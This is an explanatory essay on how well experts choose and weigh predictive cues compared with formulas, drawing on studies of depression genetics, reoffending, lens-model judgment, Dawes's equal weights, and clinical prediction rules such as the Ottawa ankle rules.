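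In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes, each of which had featured in at least ten studies of depression, in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that the best-known variants in these genes were associated with depression or changed how strongly people reacted to adversity. They also compared the candidates with other genes, a comparison missing from Einhorn's study. As a group, the 18 candidates were no more strongly associated with depression than the other genes were, so choosing genes at random would have worked about as well.

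Large genetic samples often rely on brief questionnaires, so Border and colleagues examined whether crude measurement of depression could have hidden the effects of the candidate genes. They concluded that such errors were unlikely to explain the results, because samples that large should have revealed effects of the size reported in earlier studies even if measurement error had greatly weakened them.

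This test also gives better evidence about causes than the Fragile Families models do. People receive their genes at conception, so depression can't change them, and neither can most of the things that confound a survey answer. Ancestry can still create a misleading association, and a variant may be associated with depression only because it is near the one that matters. But if changing a common variant substantially affected the risk of depression, people with and without it should become depressed at different rates. For the candidates, the rates did not differ.

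The biological reasoning was plausible and persuaded a whole field, but the fact that a drug acts on a gene's product does not mean that common differences in the gene affect who becomes depressed. Studies that scan the whole genome without favouring any gene have been more productive. In 2019, David Howard and colleagues reported 102 variants associated with depression, each with a very small effect, in data from more than 800,000 people.

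### Denial, empathy and reoffending

Clinicians who assess people convicted of sexual offences have to judge who is likely to reoffend. Denying the offence and lacking empathy for the victim both seem to matter a great deal. Treatment programmes have commonly tried to change both, which implies a belief that they cause reoffending and don't only predict it.

In 1998, Karl Hanson and Monique Bussière combined the results of 61 studies that had followed sexual offenders after release. On average, 13.4% were known to have committed another sexual offence. The best predictors were signs of deviant sexual interests, such as physical arousal to images of children, which had a correlation of 0.32 with sexual reoffending. The correlation was 0.19 for earlier sexual offences, 0.03 for lack of victim empathy and 0.02 for denial. Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon repeated the analysis in 2005 with 82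 studies and 29,450 offenders. Deviant interests and a generally antisocial way of life were the main predictors, while denial, victim empathy and stated motivation for treatment again had little or no relationship with reoffending.

So the experts' list was partly right, since clinicians also pay attention to past offences and sexual interests. The mistaken items resemble the signs in the Chapmans' drawings. Denial and callousness seem like traits of someone who will offend again. A clinician sees them during the interview, but learns much later, if ever, whether the person did.

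Defenders of these signs reply that the studies measured them badly. Someone facing a parole board has good reason to feign remorse, and researchers often had to code denial as a simple yes or no from old files. Random measurement error does weaken correlations. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation that is not error. With a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.02 would imply a true one of about 0.03. For denial to be as good a predictor as earlier offences, the reliability would have to be about 0.01, meaning that almost all of the measure's variation was error.

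The reply is stronger if the measurement errors are not random. The people with the least remorse may be the best at faking it, in which case the measure could completely hide a real link. But a clinician in an interview has the same problem as the researcher, so even if true empathy matters, the clinician's impression of it may be useless as a cue.

An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. In 2007, Kevin Nunes and colleagues found that denial was associated with more sexual reoffending among low-risk offenders and less among high-risk ones. If that is right, denial is relevant, but a clinician who treats it as a bad sign in everyone will be wrong about many of the people most likely to reoffend.

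All these figures concern prediction. They weaken the case for treating denial and lack of empathy as causes, but only an experiment could show whether changing them would prevent offences. Earlier offences are much better predictors, but no programme can change them.

### Few strong cues or many weak ones

The experts did best where a few cues carried most of the available information. Suppose that all the cues are independent. The R² of the best linear formula is then the sum of the squared correlations between each cue and the outcome. Four cues with correlations of 0.2 give an R² of 0.16, and so do 1,600 cues with correlations of 0.01. An expert who names the four stronger cues captures the full R² of 0.16, while one who names four of the 1,600 weaker cues captures only 0.0004, and no list that a person could draw up from memory would do much better.

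Weak cues are also much harder to discover. A researcher needs roughly 8/r² cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, which is about 200 cases for a correlation of 0.2 and about 80,000 for a correlation of 0.01. A clinician might see 200 relevant cases in a few years, and a profession that keeps records certainly will, but nobody sees 80,000. A researcher who looks for such weak cues in a few hundred people will mostly find coincidences.

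Experience can reveal that past offences matter, because they have a fairly strong link with the outcome and courts have recorded them for generations. It can also reveal the importance of earlier hardship in a family, and of age and previous illnesses, which appear in many medical risk rules. The genetics of depression is at the other extreme, with so many small effects that even with a correct theory of the biology, researchers would not know which gene to pick. The Fragile Families data lie in between. Four variables captured most of what anyone could predict, but the thousands of others contained a little more information, which models lost when people chose which variables to keep.

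People can fail to name a cue even when it is strongly predictive, as the missing hardship question shows. The participants in that survey had plenty of experience with poverty and with the data. They were asked for predictors but mostly offered explanations, and the best predictor of a family's hardship probably did very little to explain it.

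## Weighing the cues, and knowing which cues one has weighed

After choosing cues, a person still has to decide how much each should count. The weight of a cue is how much a judgment or an outcome changes when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. An admissions officer gives some weight to test scores, earlier marks and letters of reference. Each of these also has a weight in how well the students later do. Dawes thought that people were bad at weighting cues, and psychologists have a standard way of measuring how bad they are.

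The method goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured the cues as a lens through which a judge looks at something out of sight, such as an applicant's future marks. A researcher collects cases for which the cues, the judge's estimates and the true outcomes are all available, and fits two regressions to the same cues:

outcome = Σ (bⱼ × cueⱼ) + error

judgment = Σ (wⱼ × cueⱼ) + error

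The b's are the weights that best predict the outcome, and the w's are the weights that best reproduce the judge's estimates. The lens model equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered these quantities from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The figures below come from that working paper. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ a little.

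| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ (achievement) | Correlation between the judge's estimates and the outcomes | 0.55 |
| G (matching) | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.81 |
| Re (predictability) | Correlation between the best weighted sum of the cues and the outcomes | 0.79 |
| Rs (consistency) | Correlation between the judge's own weighted sum and the judge's actual estimates | 0.80 |
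| C | Correlation between the errors of the two regressions | 0.05 |

Re is a property of the task, and a judge can raise it only by finding better cues. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) use 1 − Re² to estimate what other writers call "objective ignorance". With an Re of 0.79, the cues leave about 38% of the variation in the outcome unexplained. C rises above zero when the judge knows something that the researcher left out of the regressions, or combines the cues in a way that a weighted sum doesn't capture. It averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so the experts seemed to have some knowledge that the regressions left out.

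With average values, the first part of the equation is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80, or about 0.51, and the second part adds about 0.02. The total of 0.53 is slightly below the observed 0.55 because a product of averages differs from an average of products. A perfectly consistent judge has an Rs of 1, which makes the second part zero and leaves 0.81 × 0.79, or about 0.64. A judge with perfect weights but average consistency would reach about 0.65. So the average judge loses roughly as much accuracy by applying weights inconsistently as by having the wrong ones.

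The average for matching overstates how well people do in realistic cases. G was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more than three, and every field study in the collection had more than three. With more than three cues, matching was better when judges had to work out the cue values themselves (0.80) than when an experimenter supplied them (0.67). Experts had a lower average G than novices (0.68 against 0.83), but they faced tasks that a weighted sum fitted less well. After adjusting for this, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but were no better at matching the right weights.

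Practice did help, raising achievement by an average of 0.18 over about a hundred trials. The most effective feedback was information about how the cues really relate to the outcome. Its advantage was modest, though, since the product of matching and consistency rose by 0.35 with such information and by 0.28 with no feedback, and the groups started from different levels. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that hearing the outcomes alone improved performance, although earlier research had found that it helps in simple tasks with two cues. This is a problem for professions that rely on experience, because outcomes are usually the only feedback practitioners get, and nobody can tell a doctor the true weights until someone has worked them out from data.

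All these figures concern prediction. If the clinic in the invented town records stained fingers but not smoking, a doctor who weights the stains exactly as the regression does has a G of 1 while relying on a feature that causes nothing.

### Why rough weights are often good enough

A judge's weights can be quite wrong without much loss of accuracy. Suppose that an outcome depends on two uncorrelated cues, that the first should get twice the weight of the second, and that a judge reverses the weights. G is then the correlation between 2X + Y and X + 2Y, which is still 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as test scores and school marks might, G is 0.93. A judge who weighted the two uncorrelated cues equally would have a G of 0.95.

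Other mistakes cost much more. In the next table, the outcome depends equally on four uncorrelated cues.

| What the judge does | G |
|---|---|
| Gives two of the cues twice the weight of the other two | 0.95 |
| Ignores one of the four | 0.87 |
| Weights all four equally, but one in the wrong direction | 0.50 |
| Weights all four equally, and twelve useless cues as well | 0.50 |

Getting a cue's direction wrong is far worse than leaving the cue out. Adding many useless cues is just as bad, so equal weighting depends on someone choosing the cues well.

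Dawes gave a real example from the University of Oregon, where the psychology faculty rated 111 graduate students in 1969, up to five years after their admission. Their application files provided three measures: a standard test score, undergraduate marks and the selectivity of the student's college. Predictions from a regression on these measures correlated 0.38 with the faculty's ratings of students whose data had not been used to fit it. The sum of the three measures, after they were put on a common scale, correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19.

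The last figure is weak evidence against the committee. It rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. With so few students, the 95% interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the results for both formulas. The sample also included no one the committee had rejected, so it can't be used to judge how well the committee spotted the weakest applicants.

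Equal weights can beat weights fitted to the data because a regression also fits chance patterns in its sample, which do not recur in new cases. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before they do better. Half the Oregon sample supplied about 18 per cue, so the two methods should have performed similarly, and chance probably accounts for some of the gap.

### Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

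If inconsistency makes people's judgments so much less accurate, a simple remedy is to work out a judge's weights from past judgments and apply them with a formula. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. In one study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year marks of psychology graduate students, and the formula derived from each student's predictions was more accurate than the student.

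Dawes at first explained such results by supposing that the formula kept the judge's sound principles and removed the effects of headaches, boredom and fatigue. A research assistant then built 10,000 formulas for each task, giving each cue's weight the correct sign but a random size. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) wrote, "I was wrong." The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

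| What people had to predict | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate marks (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate marks (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

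A person had set the direction of each cue in the random formulas, so only the sizes of the weights were random. If many uncorrelated cues deserve equal weight, weights drawn in this way have a G of about 0.8, close to the human average of 0.81. The result therefore suggests that most of the useful knowledge in experts' weights is about the direction of each cue, and that experts add little by judging one cue more important than another.

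Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel compared how well these overall ratings, and formulas that combined the same seven scores, predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

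| | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, the same for every candidate (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, drawn afresh for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of 10,000 draws at Company A and in every draw in both samples from Company B. In the Company B samples, the psychologists did about as well as a formula that picked new random weights for each candidate. Yu and Kuncel attribute this to inconsistency, but they had too few candidates per psychologist to tell whether each psychologist was inconsistent or some applied poor weights consistently. Either way, the psychologists' scores on the seven qualities contained information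 that they failed to use in their overall ratings. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, likewise found a substantial loss of validity when people combined the data in their heads.

The gain from modelling the judge varies a lot between tasks. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 52 tasks from 35 studies, excluding tasks in which judges received feedback. The model was more accurate than the judge in 42 of the 52 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. For novices the gain was 0.12. For experts it was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so they may not gain at all. Weather forecasters predicted temperature and rain as well as their models did. In one study, clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their models,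 perhaps because they combined the signs in ways a weighted sum could not copy. In another study of the same task, the models did slightly better.

### When equal weights fail

Everything above assumes that people know the direction of each cue, but the direction can change from place to place, as it did for stained hands in the walnut town.

Even in one place, some cues predict a higher outcome in some cases and a lower one in others. According to Dawes, for a weighted sum to work well, a higher value on each cue must predict a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other cues. The word "not" in a film review breaks this condition, because "not good" means bad and "not bad" means tolerable. Denial of a sexual offence would also break it if its link with reoffending really reverses between low-risk and high-risk offenders.

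Interactions do much less harm when they don't reverse the direction of any cue's effect. In one of the experiments that Dawes reviewed, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters had computed the values by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding up the products, so the effect of each property depended on the other two. A plain sum of the three still correlated 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the average participant.

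Equal weights also do badly when one cue matters far more than the rest. Suppose an outcome depends on four uncorrelated cues with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1. Weighting them equally gives a G of 0.64, while using the first cue alone gives 0.99. One cue may also have mattered far more than the rest in a study of bankruptcy, in which 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would fail within three years. According to Dawes, the officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and formulas that imitated them were right about 72%. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right about 80%, and only nine officers did better.

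People generally seem to find tasks harder when each cue outweighs all the smaller ones put together. Karelaia and Hogarth found that average achievement in these tasks was 0.51, compared with 0.66 in tasks where all the cues deserved equal weight. Judges in the unequally weighted tasks matched the weights less well and were less consistent. They may have expected every cue to matter.

With enough data, fitted weights are better than equal weights. The neurosis and psychosis figures come from 861 patients with 11 test scores each, which is plenty for stable weights. The regression reached 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Of the 29 clinicians who judged those patients, five beat the equal weights and none beat the regression.

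A formula can also miss a rare fact that ought to override everything else, such as a job candidate's record of fraud. An expert who notices it will avoid this mistake. Yu and Kuncel accept this but doubt that it happens often enough to matter, since such facts are rare and people tend to see them when they aren't there. In their data, any successes of this kind were too few for the psychologists to outperform a simple sum.

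### Can people report their own weights?

A researcher can infer how much weight a judge gives each cue from many judgments, as in the lens model, or can just ask the judge. Asking takes much less work, and it is what engineers usually do when they consult a specialist about which features matter. It works only if people know which features they have been relying on, which is a separate question from whether those features predict or cause the outcome.

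In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people mostly do not know which cues they have weighed. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have influenced them, much as an outsider would.

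Doctors have done poorly on similar tests. Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that also contained their colleagues' policies. The doctors had stated some of these policies themselves, and the researchers had inferred others from the doctors' decisions. The doctors recognised their stated policies no better than their inferred ones.

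A second study recorded which information 30 family doctors looked at before deciding whether to prescribe. The doctors' ratings of how much each item had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions. Harries and colleagues suggest that doctors know what they pay attention to. That would help explain the ratings, because a doctor may check every patient's age but rarely let it change the decision.

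Laboratory experiments on learning from cues have given mixed results. Participants typically predict an outcome from several cues, some of them irrelevant, and learn after each guess what the outcome was. Then they make more judgments without feedback and rate how relevant each cue is. In some experiments that added random noise to the feedback, judgments seemed to draw partly on beliefs people could state and partly on knowledge they could not. On the harder tasks, people learned little that they could put into words, but their stated beliefs still influenced their judgments and made those judgments worse.

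By contrast, *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (Lagnado, Newell and colleagues, 2006) found that people who had learned a task with four cues could accurately describe how the cues worked and how they had used them. The difference may lie in how researchers ask. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviewed this research and concluded that poor tests of awareness had led psychologists to exaggerate unconscious influences. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) points out that such a test compares two estimates of how a judge used the cues, the researcher's inference and the judge's description, and that either may be wrong when they differ. For instance, if two symptoms nearly always occur together, regression can't show which of them a doctor relies on, and the doctor's own account may be more accurate.

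### Choosing homes and films

The best evidence that people can report their weights comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes in a table. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone.

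Morris and colleagues then inferred the weights from the choices. Only 40% of these participants added up all the attributes with graded weights, though older studies had assumed that everybody does. They therefore fitted several models to each person's choices, one for each plausible combination of shortcuts, and then compared the best-fitting weights with the reported ones.

The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding participants who used only one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% named the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

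The researchers recruited observers to test whether participants were only reasoning like outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Of the 1,144 people in the five studies, 421 were observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants had no such bonus, but their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The gap suggests that participants had some inside knowledge, though they may also have drawn on memories of their past choices. Observers still did fairly well, so part of what looks like self-knowledge may be sensible guesswork.

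Specialists had expected a much lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to forecast the average correlation. Their mean forecast was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

These results came from favourable conditions, so they don't overturn the findings on doctors. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and they saw every attribute laid out by name. A doctor gathers information in conversation, under time pressure, over months of practice. Morris and colleagues think that influences may be harder to notice when nobody spells out the attributes. Individual accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how insightful people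 believed themselves to be. An engineer who interviews one specialist therefore can't easily tell whether that specialist is one of the accurate ones.

When people judge homes or films, their weights express preferences. No outcome can show that someone is mistaken to care more about a quiet street than a large kitchen, but a doctor's weights can match the disease well or badly. The lens model equation has no term for self-knowledge, so a judge with perfect insight can have a G of zero. The psychologists in the Chapmans' survey may have known exactly how much they relied on unusual eyes in a drawing, even though the eyes had no diagnostic value.

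Some of the learning experiments showed people the weights they had been using, to test directly whether self-knowledge improves judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence in their meta-analysis that this helped.

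## Clinical prediction rules: doctors' chosen signs put to the test

A clinical prediction rule is a formula or checklist that turns a few findings about a patient into an estimate of risk or a recommendation. It fixes in advance which cues count and by how much, which removes the inconsistency that made the judges in the lens-model studies much less accurate. Building a rule also tests doctors' beliefs about signs, because researchers record every sign that doctors consider relevant, including those that turn out to be useless, and can compare the signs they keep with the ones they drop.

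One example is the Ottawa ankle rules, which help doctors decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. In *Dr. Ian Stiell’s emergency department rulebook*, a profile from Canada's health research agency (CIHR), Stiell, who developed the rules, recalls that emergency doctors used to order X-rays for ankle injuries without really assessing the patient. Hospital records from the time are consistent with his account. Doctors at three hospitals X-rayed 95% of 1,831 adults with ankle injuries, and the yield of important fractures was about 13%.

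Yet experienced doctors were already good at judging which patients had fractures. When 21 of them estimated each patient's chance of a fracture, and each patient with a fracture was compared with each patient without one, the patient with the fracture had the higher estimate in about 88% of pairs. The doctors put the chance at 0% or 10% for more than half of their patients. So they had useful knowledge of the signs but no agreed threshold below which it was safe to skip the X-ray.

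### Thirty-two signs and two survivors

In *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography*, Stiell, Greenberg and colleagues (1992) had emergency physicians record 32 standardised findings for each patient before the X-ray. The main study included 750 adults and followed a pilot with 155.

The researchers checked whether doctors could agree on each sign, using a statistic called kappa:

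κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors each call half of all ankles swollen, they will agree on 50% of patients by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. A sign that two examiners disagree on is a poor basis for a shared rule, even if one of them reads it very well.

Stiell and colleagues then compared each sign with the X-rays and looked for combinations that predicted fractures. One of their methods, recursive partitioning, splits the patients by one sign, splits those groups by another, and continues until some groups contain almost no fractures. The resulting rule applied to patients with pain near the malleoli, the bony bumps on either side of the ankle. It recommended an X-ray for anyone who was 55 or older, had tenderness at the back edge or tip of either bump, or could not bear weight either just after the injury or in the emergency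 department. The table shows how the rule sorted the 689 ankle X-ray series.

| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three signs | 70 | 371 |
| None of the three signs | 0 | 248 |

The rule detected 100% of the fractures (its sensitivity) and cleared 40% of the unbroken ankles (its specificity). Having one of the signs is only weak evidence of a fracture, because 16% of the patients with a sign had one, compared with 10% of all patients. The rule is useful because 248 people could have gone home without an X-ray, which would have saved 36% of the X-rays.

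The score on these patients was perfect partly because the researchers had searched the same data for a combination that missed no fractures. Even without that problem, finding all 70 fractures is compatible with a true miss rate of about 4%.

Several plausible signs of ankle fracture failed the test. Some earlier researchers had found no swelling in 11% of malleolar fractures, although others had thought that an ankle without swelling could not be broken. *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians’ Radiography Decisions* (Syrowatka, 2012) classes swelling or bruising, limited movement and age as related cues that add nothing once a doctor has checked tenderness and weight-bearing. It classes a previous fracture, a cracking sound and the patient's sex as unrelated. A doctor may therefore be right that swelling is associated with fractures and still gain nothing by looking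 for swelling after those two checks.

The original rule included age. In 1993, Stiell and colleagues tested that rule on 1,032 new patients. It detected all 121 malleolar fractures, and a companion rule for the middle of the foot missed one of 49. They used these patients to refine both rules, dropped age, and tested the new versions on another 453 people. The new versions detected all 69 fractures. The final ankle rule uses only tenderness at particular places on the bone and inability to bear weight.

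The rules also worked far from Ottawa. In *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006) found that the rules detected all 37 fractures in 200 patients, with a specificity of about 40%. In 2003, Lucas Bachmann and colleagues combined 27 studies with 15,581 patients and estimated that if 15% of patients have a fracture, fewer than 1.4% of those the rules clear will have one. Doctors also ordered fewer X-rays, at least where researchers introduced the rules. According to *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994), ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that adopted the rules, with no such fall at a comparison hospital.

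The fracture causes both surviving signs, the tenderness and the trouble with walking, so a strong painkiller could remove them without mending the bone. A patient with nerve damage from diabetes might have a broken ankle but little pain, and the rule could miss the fracture. A good predictor need not be a cause, and the studies of rules and doctors discussed here test only prediction.

Doctors who know the rule still attend to signs it leaves out. Syrowatka analysed the decisions of 113 Canadian emergency physicians on 20 written cases. All but one, who left the question blank, said they knew the rules, but signs outside the ankle rule received about 45% of the total weight in their decisions. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation ignores whether a weight is positive or negative, so random variation in a doctor's 20 answers gives some weight even to signs the doctor disregards.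 The rule's two signs accounted for about three quarters of the total influence when it was measured by how much of the variation in decisions each sign explained. The doctors ordered an X-ray in 25% of the cases where the rule advised against it.

### Choosing predictors by knowledge or by data

The Ottawa researchers drew up their list of signs from clinical knowledge, then used data to shorten it. Modellers differ on how much to rely on the data for this second step. Some choose a small set of predictors from earlier research and keep all of them in the model, whether or not each is statistically significant in the new sample. Others start with a long list and use an algorithm to shorten it. Backward stepwise selection, for example, repeatedly removes the least significant predictor until all those left pass a threshold.

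Stepwise selection is risky in small samples because chance can make a real predictor miss the threshold or a useless one meet it. The weights of the selected predictors also tend to be too large, because a predictor is more likely to be selected when chance has exaggerated its effect.

In 2000, Ewout Steyerberg and colleagues compared the two approaches using data on patients with heart attacks. They built models of death within 30 days from small samples and tested them on other patients. Stepwise selection at the usual 5% threshold did relatively poorly. Models that kept a limited number of important predictors chosen in advance did substantially better, as long as the researchers also shrank the weights towards zero. Using outside knowledge about whether each predictor should raise or lower the risk also helped. This fits Dawes's experiments with random weights, in which much of people's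 useful knowledge about a cue was its direction.

A common guideline is to have at least ten patients with the outcome for each candidate predictor. Stiell and colleagues would have needed 320 fractures for the 32 candidate signs in the ankle series, but they had 70, or about two per sign. The ankle rule could therefore easily have been a fluke, and the later tests on new patients are much better evidence for it than the original result. Richard Riley and colleagues have since proposed more careful sample size calculations that also account for how common the outcome is and how well the model is likely to predict it.

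With much more data, researchers have less reason to cut the list of variables by hand. In 2018, Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues trained models on the full electronic records of 216,221 hospital stays. On the pairwise measure used above for the ankle doctors, their predictions of death in hospital scored 0.95 at one hospital and 0.93 at another. An early-warning score built from findings that clinicians had selected scored 0.85 and 0.86. The models differed in both method and variables, so the choice of variables may explain only part of the gap. But the result agrees with that of the Fragile Families models, which also lost accuracy when researchers removed every variable that people had not named. Researchers relying on clinical knowledge can also include doubtful predictors, such as the race term in some older formulas for kidney function.

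### Finished rules against doctors

Psychologists have long argued that formulas predict better than experts. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared the two on predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' experience made no clear difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

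Reviews of medical diagnosis have come to a different conclusion. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies in which doctors and a rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and throat infections. It compared how many patients each method cleared and how many of those patients had the disease. In 46 comparisons, no rule did better than the doctors on both measures.

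Their counts imply that the rule was better on one measure and no worse on the other in 9 comparisons, and worse on at least one measure and better on neither in 16. The two methods were similar on both measures in 17, and the rule was better on one measure and worse on the other in the remaining 4.

"Similar" here means that a statistical test found no difference, but a small study can easily miss a real one. In one study of 80 children with ankle injuries, the Ottawa rules detected all 17 fractures and the doctors detected 11. The review counts the missed diagnoses as similar, and because the rules cleared only 24% of the children while the doctors cleared 68%, it concludes that the rules did worse. Many parents would disagree, since the doctors missed six fractures. The larger study, of 647 adults, is stronger evidence against the rules. They and the doctors each missed one of 41 fractures,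 but the doctors would have skipped the X-ray for 62% of patients and the rules for only 24%. However, the doctors probably knew that everyone would get an X-ray anyway, and it is easier to decide against an X-ray when the decision won't affect the patient.

David Schriger and colleagues looked at how often researchers compare decision aids with doctors' unaided judgment. They found 171 studies of decision aids in a leading emergency medicine journal between 1998 and 2015, according to the abstract in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017). Only 21 had such a comparison, either in the article or elsewhere, and the aid did better in two. According to ACEP Now's *published clinical decision aids may lack validation* (2018), those two were a neural network for patients with chest pain and the Canadian C-Spine Rule for neck injuries. Six aids did worse than doctors,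 and the rest showed no clear difference.

That is a poor record, but most of the 171 studies were of things like a single blood test or scan, and only 48 were of formal decision instruments. The other 150 aids could be better or worse than doctors. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of the literature, notes that some researchers want rules compared with clinical judgment during development, because a rule that adds nothing to that judgment isn't worth a trial.

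### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Grove and colleagues also found many ties, and rules that are "seldom superior" to doctors can still often be as good. A rule that only matches an experienced doctor could still help a junior doctor.

Another difference is that Grove and colleagues compared overall accuracy, while Sanders and colleagues counted missed diagnoses and false alarms separately. The balance between these two errors depends on the threshold for ordering further tests. One study in the Sanders review tested the PERC rule, a checklist for ruling out pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), on 8,138 patients. Of the patients the rule cleared, 1.3% had a clot, compared with 3.0% of those the doctors considered low-risk. But the rule cleared only 24% of all patients, while the doctors considered 67% low-risk. A doctor who became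 more cautious would also miss fewer clots and clear fewer people. Sanders and colleagues think that differences in thresholds explain most of the trade-offs they found. If so, these results are weak evidence about whether the doctor or the rule interprets the signs better.

The tasks also differ. The studies that Grove and colleagues combined include many forecasts of human behaviour, where the outcome may be years away and the forecaster may never learn it. Emergency doctors judge the patient's present condition, and a scan often settles the question the same day. Their work is closer to the kind in which Kahneman and Klein would trust intuition. But Grove and colleagues found that formulas had an advantage across different kinds of task, so this difference can't be the whole explanation.

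A doctor at the bedside also has information that the rule leaves out, such as how ill a patient looks or how the pain began. In 1996, Grove and Paul Meehl discussed the eight studies, out of 136, in which clinicians had clearly outperformed the formula. They attributed these results mainly to chance and to the extra information the clinicians had received.

Taking part in the research may have improved the doctors' performance. In 33 of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues analysed, doctors filled in a structured form before or while giving their opinion, and these forms could include the rule's own signs. A form with an entry for tenderness at the tip of the malleolus, for example, reminds the doctor to press there. The "unaided" doctors may therefore have had much of the benefit of the rule's list of signs, and lacked only its method of adding them up.

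Sometimes the rule also contains the doctor's judgment. Philip Wells and colleagues derived the best-known score for pulmonary embolism in 2000, starting from 40 clinical variables. Seven items survived:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 |
| Doctor considers other diagnoses less likely than embolism | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 |
| Recent surgery or immobility | 1.5 |
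| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Cancer | 1 |

The items have different causal roles. Surgery and cancer can help cause clots, while a fast heartbeat usually results from the embolism. The second item, the doctor's overall opinion, carries as many points as the strongest physical sign. Doctors can base it on anything they have noticed, including things that aren't on any form.

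In a 2005 study that Sanders and colleagues include, Christopher Kabrhel and colleagues used doctors' answers to that item alone as the measure of clinical judgment. They compared this measure with the full score in 607 patients, 61 of whom had an embolism.

| Who counts as low-risk | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for whom another diagnosis is at least as likely | 54% | 76% |
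| Patients with a Wells score of 4 or less | 59% | 78% |
| Patients with a Wells score below 2 | 79% | 57% |

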